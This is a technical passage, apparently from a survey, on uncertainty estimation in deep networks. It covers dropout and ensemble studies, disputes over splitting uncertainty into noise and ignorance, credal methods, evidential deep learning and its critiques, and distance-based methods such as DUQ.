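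Monte Carlo dropout can be used with any network already trained with dropout, so *Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025), a software library, lists it among the post-hoc methods and puts ensembles in a separate family.

Researchers describe both techniques as approximations to the Bayesian average. For parameters $w$ and training data $\mathcal{D}$, this is

$$p(y \mid x, \mathcal{D}) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid \mathcal{D})\, dw.$$

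In a Bayesian average, every setting of the parameters contributes a prediction, weighted by how plausible the data make that setting. Nobody can compute this average exactly for a large network. Gal and Ghahramani showed that training with dropout amounts to fitting a simple approximation to the weighting $p(w \mid \mathcal{D})$. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues presented ensembles as a non-Bayesian alternative, and later authors reinterpreted them as a rough Bayesian average. Gillis and Trappenberg use 2020 work by Fort and colleagues to explain how the two techniques differ. Dropout passes all stay close to one solution, whereas networks trained from different random starts reach distinct solutions separated by poor parameter settings.

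### What the average hides

The entropy decomposition introduced earlier measures disagreement as mutual information, which counts as model ignorance. The table shows this decomposition for three pairs of binary classification networks. Entropies are in bits, and the last column gives the variance of the two probabilities, a simpler measure of disagreement.

| Members' probabilities for the first class | Average | Total entropy | Data noise | Model ignorance | Variance |
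|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

The averaged prediction is 50/50 in every row, so a system that refers cases based on the confidence of the average would treat all three pairs alike, even though only the last two pairs disagree.

Disagreement also affects the ordinary confidence score. The highest value of an average can never exceed the average of the members' highest values:

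$$\max_k \bar p_k \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \max_k p_{m,k}.$$

When members favour different classes, the ensemble's confidence falls below theirs. Most of the tests below measure this lowered confidence, not the disagreement term.

### Six datasets and eighty corruptions

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, compared certainty signals on data that differed increasingly from the training set. They tested the plain softmax value, temperature scaling fitted on unshifted data, Monte Carlo dropout, ensembles of ten networks, and variational inference, a Bayesian method that learns a probability distribution for each parameter. They also tested versions of dropout and variational inference that affect only the last layer and need less computation.

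| Data | Task | Shifted inputs | Inputs from no known class |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits | Rotated or displaced digits | Letters |
| CIFAR-10 | Small photographs, 10 classes | 16 corruptions at 5 levels | House numbers |
| ImageNet | Photographs, 1,000 classes | 16 corruptions at 5 levels | None |
| 20 Newsgroups | Messages from 10 discussion groups | Messages from 10 other groups | Sentences from another text collection |
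| Criteo | Clicks on advertisements, 37 million records | Randomly replaced categories | None |
| Bacterial DNA | 10 classes of bacteria | None | 60 other classes |

The corruptions included blur and fog, and each had five levels, which gave 80 altered versions of the CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets. Accuracy fell with every method as the corruption grew. Confidence fell less than accuracy, so the ECE rose, whereas an ideal signal would have fallen at the same rate as accuracy and kept the ECE constant. The table gives the ECE in percentage points, with lower and upper quartiles taken across the corrupted test sets.

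| Method | CIFAR-10, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile | ImageNet, lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain softmax | 5.7 | 12.7 | 28.8 | 5.7 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.2 | 4.9 | 18.0 | 3.1 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 2.1 | 3.4 | 17.4 | 1.7 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Dropout, last layer only | 6.9 | 13.6 | 29.2 | 3.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Variational inference | 2.9 | 6.4 | 18.7 | – | – | – |
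| Ensemble of ten | 3.1 | 3.7 | 11.0 | 2.2 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

Temperature scaling worked well under small shifts but got worse as the shift grew, because its single parameter is fitted on ordinary images and doesn't adapt to corrupted ones. It still improved on the plain softmax value for both photograph collections. On the mildest CIFAR-10 corruptions, dropout and temperature scaling had lower calibration error than ensembles, but ensembles had the lowest on the severe ones. On ImageNet, the upper quartile of the ensemble's calibration error, 5.3 points, was below the plain classifier's lower quartile. Ensembles were also the most accurate method under shift.

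On the newsgroup messages, only ensembles had consistently higher entropy for the unfamiliar groups, which a system needs in order to withhold answers above an entropy threshold. Five networks gave most of the benefit, although ensembles of up to 50 did slightly better.

The other datasets limit how far one can generalise. On MNIST, variational inference had the lowest accuracy on ordinary digits but did best under strong shift, and Ovadia and colleagues found it hard to get working on larger problems. On the advertising data, temperature scaling raised the median ECE from the uncorrected network's 9.7 points to 11.3, and the ensemble was also slightly worse at 10.0. The ensemble's Brier score was the best at most levels of shift, but dropout had a better score once more than 60% of the categories were random.

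The DNA test shows how large the remaining errors can be. Ovadia and colleagues mixed sequences from known and unknown bacteria and kept only the predictions with a confidence of at least 0.9. Ensembles did best, but fewer than 65% of their predictions above this threshold were right. If the confidence scores were accurate probabilities, at least 90% would have been.

### One larger network instead

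Ensembles have more parameters than single networks, so their advantage might come from size alone. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by training networks with twice as many filters. These were neither more accurate nor better calibrated under medium or strong corruption, so the team concluded that capacity was not the reason. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well on familiar data and reached a different conclusion.

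Abe and colleagues examined the claim that ensemble members disagree more on unfamiliar inputs. Across ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, both the disagreement and each member's own uncertainty were higher on shifted images. When the researchers compared familiar and shifted images with the same average member uncertainty, the disagreement was almost identical. The remaining differences were a few percentage points or statistically insignificant. An ensemble's disagreement therefore added little information about the shift beyond what was in its members' own probabilities.

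Abe and colleagues then asked what disagreement does measure. If $B$ is the Brier score summed over all classes, then

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} B(p_m, y) - B(\bar p, y) = \sum_k \mathrm{Var}_m(p_{m,k}).$$

If one network gives the first of two classes a probability of 1, another gives it 0, and that class is correct, their Brier scores are 0 and 2, which average 1. Averaging their predictions gives each class a probability of 0.5 and a Brier score of 0.5. This improvement of 0.5 equals the variance of the predictions summed over the two classes, 0.25 for each. Disagreement, measured by this variance, therefore equals the amount by which averaging improves the Brier score, whether or not the input is unusual.

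To test whether one larger network could bring the same improvement as an ensemble on the same images, Abe and colleagues compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18 networks with one much wider network. The two had nearly the same Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set for the same classes. Their gains over a single ResNet-18 were also strongly correlated across images, at 0.81 and 0.76 on the two test sets.

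The last test measured effective robustness, which means doing better on shifted data than performance on familiar data would predict. Abe and colleagues plotted error on shifted data against error on familiar data for 137 CIFAR-10 networks and 78 ImageNet networks. The points lay close to a straight line, and ensembles fell on the same line, as did ensembles of different architectures and Monte Carlo dropout. The result also held for the log loss, the Brier score and a squared version of the calibration error. The test could not be applied to ordinary ECE, because a network's ECE on familiar data hardly predicted its ECE on shifted data, so there was no trend to compare the ensembles with.

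This last detail means that both results can be true, since ensembles had stood out most on ECE under corruption. The controls also differed. Abe and colleagues started from single networks that were as good as ensembles on ordinary images, whereas doubling a network's filters may not make it as good as a ten-member ensemble on those images. They object to treating disagreement as a safeguard against shift, but still regard ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network, partly because training one large network to match an ensemble is not always easy.

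Roschewitz and colleagues more recently tested realistic shifts instead of artificial corruptions. They found that ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, whichever correction they combined it with. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models gave the best calibration overall. Under shift, correcting each member before averaging worked better than correcting the average. Adding unrelated pictures to the held-out set helped single networks but worsened the trade-off between familiar and shifted images for ensembles.

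Earlier studies had found that ensembles are not always better calibrated than their members, and the inequality above suggests why. Averaging lowers confidence and usually raises accuracy, which corrects for overconfident members but can make an ensemble of well-calibrated members underconfident on familiar images. Under shift, that underconfidence would offset some of the excess confidence, which may be why calibrating the members before averaging helps.

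### Disputes over the split

If disagreement adds so little, calling it "model ignorance" is questionable, and Abe and colleagues advise caution in using ensembles to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* shows that the label depends on how one views the ensemble. If only one of its members will be deployed, their disagreement is uncertainty about which model to use and counts as ignorance. If the averaged prediction is itself the model, as when a hospital installs an ensemble and displays only the average, the same disagreement becomes part of that model's entropy and conventionally counts as data noise.

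The number of members also matters. According to *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026), a small ensemble cannot produce some combinations of data noise and ignorance. Suppose two networks give an average of 0.95 for the first class. They differ most if one gives 1 and the other 0.9. The total entropy is then 0.29 bits, of which 0.23 counts as data noise and only 0.05 as ignorance. With twenty networks, the same average could come from nineteen that give 1 and one that gives 0, and all 0.29 bits would count as ignorance. So when a small ensemble is confident, most of its remaining uncertainty has to count as data noise. Christensen and colleagues use this limit to help explain why measured ignorance shrinks as networks get larger, and they find that adding members reduces the problem.

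Mutual information has other faults as a measure of ignorance. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites proofs that it is not highest under complete ignorance. For instance, an observer who considers every bias of a coin equally plausible has a mutual information of only 0.28 bits out of a possible 1. The paper also cites 2025 experiments by Tomov and colleagues in which existing estimators of ignorance performed close to chance when the data contained appreciable noise. It uses variance instead and considers it free of the formal faults, although the coin observer's variance of 1/12 is also well below the maximum of 1/4.

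A further objection is that mutual information treats the parameters as random, whereas in an ordinary ensemble they vary because the developer chose different random starts. That variation may not match the uncertainty that remains given the data. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) calls treating the parameters as random a fundamentally Bayesian idea and proposes a frequentist reading of ensembles instead.

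### Ranges in place of averages

Credal methods preserve the disagreement by reporting a set of probability distributions, called a credal set, instead of one average. The simplest version, the credal wrapper, takes an ordinary ensemble and gives each class a lower and an upper probability. The two networks that both gave 0.5 produce a range of zero width, the pair at 0.8 and 0.2 produces a range of 0.2 to 0.8, and the pair at 1 and 0 produces a range of 0 to 1. A wide range indicates ignorance, and a narrow range around 0.5 indicates noise.

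In a credal deep ensemble, each member learns to output such a range. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) reports that, across three network designs, these ensembles had a lower ECE than ordinary ones and recognised unfamiliar inputs better. Gillis and Trappenberg point out that the evidence comes mainly from the method's inventors and that independent tests are scarce. There are many competing methods, and *Efficient Credal Prediction through Decalibration* (2026) compares its own with five earlier ones.

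*Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) argues that the credal wrapper improves the measurement of ignorance, but that its ranges still depend on disagreement caused by random initialisation. If all the ensemble members make the same mistake on an unfamiliar image, the range is narrow and wrong. The paper proposes training the members with distributionally robust optimisation, which prepares a model for unfavourable changes in the data, so that the range reflects more than chance differences in training.

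### Costs and cheaper ensembles

The costs below are multiples of those for one ordinary network.

| Method | Training | Computation per prediction | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout, $S$ passes | 1 | $S$ | 1 |
| Deep ensemble, $M$ networks | $M$ | $M$ | $M$ |
| Credal deep ensemble, $M$ networks | $M$ | $M$ | About $M$ |
| Snapshot ensemble, $M$ snapshots | 1 | $M$ | $M$ |
| BatchEnsemble | 1 | About 1, in one batch | Slightly above 1 |

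Dropout takes less computation to train than an ensemble, but not necessarily less to use. Ovadia and colleagues ran 128 dropout passes per photograph, compared with ten for the ensemble, though they found that most of the ensemble's improvement came from the first five or so networks. With enough hardware, the passes or networks can run in parallel, so the user need not wait longer. A single training run of a large network may use up the budget, which would rule out training five.

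Some ensembles reduce computing costs by sharing parameters or training runs between members. A snapshot ensemble saves copies of a single network at several points in its training, but the copies tend to stay close to one solution. BatchEnsemble keeps one shared matrix of parameters in each layer and multiplies it by a small adjustment for each member. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) compared it with deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout on CIFAR-10. BatchEnsemble closely matched a single network in accuracy, calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Gillis and Trappenberg explain that the adjustments were so small relative to the shared parameters that the members learned nearly the same function. A developer who chose this method to reduce computing costs would get several predictions that barely differ.

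*Perturb and Correct* (Quint, 2026) creates variety by altering a single trained network. The method randomly changes a hidden layer, then adjusts the following layer so that the outputs on a set of familiar examples stay almost the same. Repeating this produces a group of networks that agree on familiar data but can differ elsewhere. Quint reports a good balance between preserving ordinary predictions and detecting unfamiliar inputs, both on CIFAR-10 and in predicting the motion of simulated bodies. Quint also applied the method to a vision transformer trained on ImageNet. In matched comparisons, these groups took much less computation to build and much less storage than deep ensembles.

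## Networks trained to report how much evidence they have

Evidential deep learning is meant to provide information similar to an ensemble's from a single network in one pass. The developer changes the last layer and the training loss so that the outputs describe a distribution over possible class probabilities. This distribution is supposed to be narrow when the network has learned enough about similar inputs and wide when it has not. This is the clearest attempt at an intrinsic signal among the methods in use, but theorists have disputed since 2022 whether the width measures what the network hasn't learned at all.

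### Evidence in place of probabilities

Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replaced the softmax with a function that turns negative outputs into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The results $e_1, \dots, e_K$ count as evidence for the $K$ classes, and four short formulas turn them into a prediction and an uncertainty $u$:

$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k, \qquad \hat p_k = \frac{\alpha_k}{S}, \qquad u = \frac{K}{S}$$

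The numbers $\alpha_k$ are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a density to every possible set of class probabilities. They work like a tally that starts with one notional observation of each class and adds the evidence as further observations. As the total $S$ grows, the distribution concentrates around its average $\hat p$. With three classes:

| Evidence | Parameters | $S$ | Uncertainty $u$ | Class probabilities |
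|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 3 | 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |
| 27, 0, 0 | 28, 1, 1 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 |
| 9, 9, 9 | 10, 10, 10 | 30 | 0.1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 |

The first and last rows have the same class probabilities, so a softmax output would be the same for both. The first row has no evidence for any class, which corresponds to model ignorance, while the last has plenty of conflicting evidence, which corresponds to data noise. The last row also shows that $u$ is not a probability of error, because a prediction with $u = 0.1$ can still be wrong two-thirds of the time.

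Unlike softmax, these formulas depend on the overall size of the raw scores. A cat-and-dog network with scores of −4 and −6 has a softmax confidence of 0.88, but these formulas convert both scores to zero evidence, so $u$ is 1. Some later versions replace the cut-off at zero with the smooth function $\log(1 + e^z)$, as *Calibrated and uncertain?* (2025) did when evaluating binary classifiers.

### The loss and its penalty on misleading evidence

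A labelled image comes with a right class but not with a right amount of evidence. The loss therefore has to produce sensible amounts indirectly. Sensoy and colleagues used the squared error, averaged over the Dirichlet distribution. With $y_k = 1$ for the right class and 0 for the others, this is

$$L = \sum_k (y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{\hat p_k(1 - \hat p_k)}{S + 1}.$$

The first sum is the error of the average prediction and the second is the variance of the distribution. In the three-class example, 27 units of evidence for the right class give a loss of 0.01, no evidence gives 0.83, and 27 units for a wrong class give 1.81. Training therefore leads the network to assign more evidence to patterns that usually indicate the right class and less to patterns that often mislead. Two alternative losses based on logarithms produced excessive evidence and less stable results.

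This loss would leave some misleading evidence in place, because removing it may worsen the predictions for other images that share the same pattern. Sensoy and colleagues therefore added a penalty, which takes three steps to compute.

1. Set the right class's parameter back to 1, so that evidence for it costs nothing.
2. Measure how far the remaining distribution is from the uniform one, $\alpha = (1, \dots, 1)$, with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
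3. Multiply the result by a weight that rises from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data.

The penalty for evidence of 27, 0 and 0 across three classes is zero if the first class is correct and 4.11, at full weight, if it is wrong. The weight rises gradually during training because a strong early penalty could push the network to report zero evidence for images it might still learn to classify.

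Sensoy and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, then trained a larger one on five classes of CIFAR-10 and tested it on the other five. Accuracy on familiar images was close to that of the best alternatives (99.3% on digits and 83% on the five classes, where dropout reached 84% and an ensemble 79%). On unfamiliar images, the evidential networks' class probabilities had higher entropy than those of any competitor. A network that was unsure about everything would also do well on that comparison. A second result partly addresses this concern, since accuracy on familiar images rose steadily as the team discarded the predictions with the highest $u$.

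### Four outputs for a predicted number

Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, extended the idea to regression, in which a network predicts a quantity such as a distance. They assume that the true value varies around a mean $\mu$ with variance $\sigma^2$, and that both are unknown. For each target the network outputs four numbers, $\gamma$, $\nu$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$, which fix a distribution over $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. The prediction and its two uncertainties follow directly:

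$$\text{prediction} = \gamma, \qquad \text{data noise} = \frac{\beta}{\alpha - 1}, \qquad \text{model ignorance} = \frac{\beta}{\nu(\alpha - 1)}$$

Here $\nu$ acts as the number of imaginary observations of the mean, so the variance from ignorance equals the noise variance divided by $\nu$. If a network estimates a distance in metres with $\nu = 4$, $\alpha = 3$ and $\beta = 0.08$, the noise variance is 0.04 and the ignorance variance is 0.01, which correspond to standard deviations of 20 and 10 centimetres.

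The loss is the negative log-likelihood of the true value $y$ under the four outputs, plus a penalty of $\lambda\,|y - \gamma|\,(2\nu + \alpha)$, which grows with both the error and the evidence the network reports. The developer chooses $\lambda$. According to Amini and colleagues, setting it to zero leaves the network overconfident, and setting it too high inflates the uncertainty.

The main test of the evidential network was to estimate the depth of every pixel in a single photograph. The researchers trained it on more than 27,000 indoor images with measured depths and compared it with dropout and ensembles. Numerical predictions are well calibrated when, for instance, 90% of true values fall inside the 90% intervals. The calibration error was 0.033 for the evidential network, 0.048 for ensembles and 0.126 for dropout. The evidential network took 3 milliseconds per prediction, compared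 with 10 for an ensemble of five networks run in parallel, with nearly the same accuracy. Its uncertainty rose on outdoor driving scenes, which were absent from its training data, about as clearly as that of the other methods. It also rose on images deliberately altered to cause errors.

Amini and colleagues concluded that the method could enable the fast, precise uncertainty estimates needed in safety-critical fields such as autonomous driving and medical diagnosis. They also warned that people would come to trust a model's ability to catch dangerous decisions, and called for independent safeguards. In their reply to reviewers, they conceded that the method is not guaranteed to report high uncertainty far from the training data, and relied on their experiments for support.

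### Why a loss cannot teach ignorance

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) raised the first general objection in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*. An ordinary classifier can learn true probabilities from labels because losses such as the log loss are lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the real frequencies. A network that predicts a distribution over probabilities has no true distribution to match. A coin, for example, has one fixed probability of heads, so no data could show how that probability is distributed. The spread of the predicted distribution can only describe what the learner knows, and a single label carries no information about that.

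If a coin has shown seven heads in ten tosses, the best average prediction under Sensoy and colleagues' loss, without the penalty, is 0.7. Multiplying the evidence for both sides by ten leaves that average nearly unchanged and shrinks the variance term, so reporting more evidence always lowers the loss. The loss is lowest when the network reports infinite evidence and puts all the density on 0.7, and this would also be true after ten million tosses with the same share of heads. Bengs and colleagues proved this for every convex loss averaged over the network's predicted distribution, including the squared error and the log loss.

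A penalty prevents the collapse, but its weight $\lambda$ then determines how much uncertainty remains. Bengs and colleagues set two minimal requirements. The first is that expected uncertainty should fall as data accumulate, and the second is that, in the limit, the prediction should converge to the true probability with no uncertainty left. They proved that a large $\lambda$ violates the second requirement and a small $\lambda$ violates the first. The proofs may not rule out some values in between, though they expect tighter bounds to narrow that range. Reducing $\lambda$ as the dataset grows would help, but the developer would then be setting the uncertainty by hand.

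Their simulation computed the loss-minimising distribution for a fair coin and measured its uncertainty on a scale from 0 bits (full certainty) to 9.97 (complete ignorance). The result depended heavily on the penalty weight $\lambda$. After 1,000 tosses, the uncertainty was 0 at $\lambda = 0.00001$, 4.9 at 0.1, 6.4 at 1 and 8.2 at 10. Uncertainty still shrank with more data, falling at $\lambda = 0.1$ from about 6.5 bits after 100 tosses to 4.9 after 1,000, so the simulation does not show that extra data fails to reduce it. The value was also about 6.5 bits for 1,000 tosses at $\lambda = 1$ and for 10,000 at 10, as one would expect if the penalty counted once for the whole sample. Evidential networks apply the penalty to every training example, so it grows with the data.

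### Regression outputs that the data cannot determine

Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found a more specific fault in the regression version. The likelihood depends on $\nu$ and $\beta$ only through one combination of the two, so very different outputs can fit the data equally well. In the distance example, the network could also output $\nu = 0.25$ and $\beta = 0.02$:

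| $\nu$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Squared width, $\beta(1+\nu)/(\nu\alpha)$ | Data noise | Model ignorance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 0.08 | 0.033 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0.25 | 3 | 0.02 | 0.033 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Both rows give every possible true value the same likelihood, but the shares of noise and ignorance are reversed. The penalty is smaller for the lower $\nu$, whatever the data look like, so the loss keeps pushing $\nu$ towards zero and the formulas assign more and more of the variance to ignorance.

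Yet the method had worked in practice, and Meinert and colleagues investigated why. They trained 50 networks on 1,000 noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$, with $x$ between −4 and 4. Estimated ignorance was high outside that range, as Amini and colleagues had found. This happens because the penalty lowers $\nu$ during training in proportion to the current error, so $\nu$ falls fastest where the early errors are largest, and more slowly as the fit improves. The final ignorance estimate therefore mainly reflects how quickly the network learned each region. It is often higher where ignorance really is higher, but its size cannot be interpreted as a variance. The noise estimate was wrong as well, peaking at a standard deviation of about 0.7 when the true value was 3 everywhere.

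Meinert and colleagues then repeated the depth experiment with the original code. The reported ignorance almost equaled the overall width of the predicted distribution, which normally reflects data noise. Their own corrected measure of ignorance, $1/\sqrt{\nu}$, was less helpful for finding errors. They also trained a plain network that outputs only a mean and a standard deviation. With longer training, its standard deviation became less well calibrated but better at separating indoor from outdoor scenes. They could only speculate about the cause, but in their other experiments the predicted width was much larger than the true noise wherever the model fitted badly. The evidential network does succeed at this task, but its success does not show that it can separate ignorance from noise.

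### A target that ignores the amount of data

For classification, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly what the networks learn. They showed that several losses with different justifications are equivalent, and that a sufficiently flexible network trained on unlimited data ends up with

$$\alpha_k(x) = 1 + \frac{1}{\lambda}\, p(k \mid x),$$

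where $p(k \mid x)$ is the true probability of class $k$ for input $x$. The number of training examples does not appear in the formula. Adding up the classes gives $S = K + 1/\lambda$ for every familiar input. With three classes and $\lambda = 0.01$, an unmistakable image gets parameters of 101, 1 and 1, and an image torn evenly between two classes gets 51, 51 and 1. The uncertainty $K/S$ is 3/103, or 0.03, for both. At $\lambda = 0.1$ it is 0.23 for both, although nothing about the data has changed.

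The formula holds for losses based on the log loss. For the squared error, the target is also fixed but has no simple expression. Shen and colleagues' version of Sensoy and colleagues' loss penalises all the evidence, whereas the original exempts evidence for the correct class. This changes the target, but the target still doesn't depend on the sample size because the loss is still an average over single examples.

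Shen and colleagues also claim that Bengs and colleagues' proofs wrongly treat the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point as 0, when it is minus infinity. If they are right, the mistake affects only the results about penalised losses, since the loss without a penalty contains no entropy term. A penalised network's distribution would then keep a fixed spread rather than collapse to a point, and its uncertainty would still not vanish with more data.

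Experiments with trained networks agreed with the formula. As the training set grew, test accuracy rose but the average reported ignorance (the mutual information) stayed almost constant. The reported data noise changed with $\lambda$, although it should depend only on the data.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) defined a reference distribution that a faithful evidential network should match. Shen and colleagues summarise the finding as an inconsistency between the evidential output and this reference. They approximate the reference by training networks on different random parts of the data and recording how their predictions vary, which requires the multiple networks that evidential learning was meant to replace.

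### Useful for ranking

The critics still see uses for the signal. Meinert and colleagues argue that if high uncertainty means handing the case to a human, the exact value matters less, and a heuristic that needs no unfamiliar examples in training is "still highly valuable". Shen and colleagues accept that evidential networks detect unfamiliar inputs efficiently, and explain this by comparing them with an existing type of detector that relies on the overall size of the raw scores (logits). Training pushes the total evidence up to about $1/\lambda$ on familiar images, and unfamiliar images often fail to reach that level. This may also explain why the highest logit detected new classes better than softmax did in Jaeger and colleagues' tests.

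In line with this explanation, detection of unfamiliar images on CIFAR-10 improved as $\lambda$ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. A smaller $\lambda$ trains the network to report more evidence on familiar images, which allows a larger contrast with unfamiliar ones. But in most versions, nothing in training keeps the evidence low on unfamiliar images. Some versions include such images in training for this purpose, but Shen and colleagues found no clear advantage from doing so and noted that the results depended on the network's architecture.

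The developer of a system that refers uncertain cases therefore cannot apply Chow's rule directly to $u$, but has to find the threshold on labelled data, and find it again whenever $\lambda$ or the length of training changes. At the theoretical optimum, total evidence is the same for all familiar inputs, so the developer has to use the class probabilities to rank errors among them. Shen and colleagues used total uncertainty, which includes data noise, when they tested how well evidential networks detect their own mistakes.

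### Repairs

The most direct response to the criticism keeps the evidential output but changes what the network learns from. Shen and colleagues' Bootstrap-Distill method trains several networks on random subsets of the data, then trains one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The reported ignorance then does fall as the amount of data grows. On CIFAR-10 and especially CIFAR-100, this method and an older one that imitates an ensemble detect unfamiliar images and errors better than ordinary evidential networks do. Prediction still takes one pass, but the method no longer saves computation during training.

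Other repairs change the loss. *Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024) reports that evidential regression stops learning from examples with very high uncertainty, because the gradient there falls to zero, and adds a term that keeps training going. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, accepts the criticism and treats evidential learning as a "useful heuristic". Its method rewards spread-out distributions and stops training before they collapse to a point. This can give a usable ranking, but the amount of uncertainty then depends on the strength of the reward and the stopping time, the arbitrariness that Bengs and colleagues described.

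More general forms of the method appeared in *Uncertainty Estimation by Flexible Evidential Deep Learning* (2025), *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models* (2025) and *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning* (2026). The original four-output design is still used. *Neuromorphic Monocular Depth Estimation with Uncertainty Modeling* (2026) compares it with networks that output only a mean and a spread, and describes evidential learning as an attempt to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Developers can test any of these variants by training on a tenth of the data and then on all of it. If the reported ignorance on familiar inputs does not fall, the signal may still rank cases for referral, but developers cannot use it to judge whether collecting more data would help.

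## Networks that measure distance from their training data

Fuxin Li, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, led a project called "Understanding when a deep network is going to be wrong". The Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works on large-scale risks from technology, recommended $121,642 for it under its AI safety grants. According to Kumar's *AI Researcher Fuxin Li* (2016), Li proposed to estimate confidence from the distance between a new input and the region of inputs where the trained network works. The estimate would be used as a safeguard, for example to stop a robot from acting on an object its network had probably misidentified.

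In the first year, Li's team worked on adversarial images, which look normal to people but contain small changes that make a network misclassify them. The team built a detector for these images rather than trying to classify them correctly. A series of simple classifiers examined the outputs of the network's early layers and judged whether the image came from the same distribution as normal images. An attacker would have to fool every classifier. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), here the probability that a manipulated image looks more suspicious than a normal one, exceeded 96%. Marquart (2017), in *Making Deep Learning More Robust*, mistakenly calls this figure "accuracy". The detector caught 90% of the manipulated images with a false alarm rate below 10%. At a false alarm rate of 10%, if one image in 1,000 were manipulated, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be genuine.

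Most defences from that period failed. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) wrote in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* that, among approaches without formal guarantees, they knew of only one that nobody had broken. Li's broader aim was for a network to recognise that an object is unfamiliar, such as a deer jumping into the road, without having learned what it is. Researchers call this task out-of-distribution detection.

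### Why confidence can rise far from the data

Hein and colleagues' main result is that an ordinary classifier's softmax value is unreliable for this task. Most image classifiers use the ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero and which the first evidential networks applied to their outputs. A network of linear layers and ReLUs divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

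Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. Because there are finitely many regions, $\alpha x$ eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on the highest logit's lead over the others grows in proportion to $\alpha$, so

$$\lim_{\alpha \to \infty} \max_k \frac{e^{z_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{z_j(\alpha x)}} = 1.$$

If one logit in a two-class network exceeds the other by $0.5\alpha$, the confidence is 0.62 at $\alpha = 1$, 0.88 at 4 and 0.993 at 10. The theorem holds for almost every direction, as long as no two classes have the same coefficients in a region. Temperature scaling does not help, because if the logits are divided by 2, the network reaches the same confidence when the input is twice as far away.

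Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so the theorem does not apply directly to images. Hein and colleagues therefore also ran experiments in which they scaled up random noise until a CIFAR-10 classifier was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 8.1. When they forced the pixels back into the valid range, the classifier was still more than 95% confident on 99.9% of these noise images. Its average confidence was 95% on CIFAR-10 test photographs and 80% on house numbers, which belong to none of its classes.

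They tried to reduce this confidence by training the network to give equal probabilities to all classes on noise images, including noise altered to provoke high confidence. The AUROC for separating CIFAR-10 photographs from house numbers rose from 0.850 to 0.981. For separating them from CIFAR-100 photographs, which look more like the training images, it stayed at about 0.85. These AUROCs compare familiar with unfamiliar inputs, not correct with wrong predictions.

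Radial basis function (RBF) networks compute each class's score from terms of the form $e^{-\gamma \|x - x_l\|^2}$, where $x$ is the input and $x_l$ is a training example. All these terms shrink towards zero as $x$ moves away from the training data, so the softmax gives every class nearly the same probability. Hein and colleagues called for deep networks with a similar guarantee.

### Distance to class centres

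Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification (DUQ), which van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network*, puts an RBF output on a deep network. The network first turns an image $x$ into a list of numbers $f(x)$, its features. DUQ then compares these features with a centre $e_c$ for each class:

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

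Here $W_c$ is a learned matrix for class $c$, $n$ is the number of entries in each centre, and $\sigma$ is the length scale, which sets how fast certainty falls with distance. The network predicts the class with the largest $K_c$ and uses that value as the certainty signal. At $\sigma = 0.1$, a typical gap of 0.1 per entry gives $K_c = 0.61$, a gap of 0.2 gives 0.14, and a gap of 0.3 gives 0.01. The values do not have to sum to 1, so a cat-and-dog network can give a bird 0.01 for both classes, which softmax cannot do.

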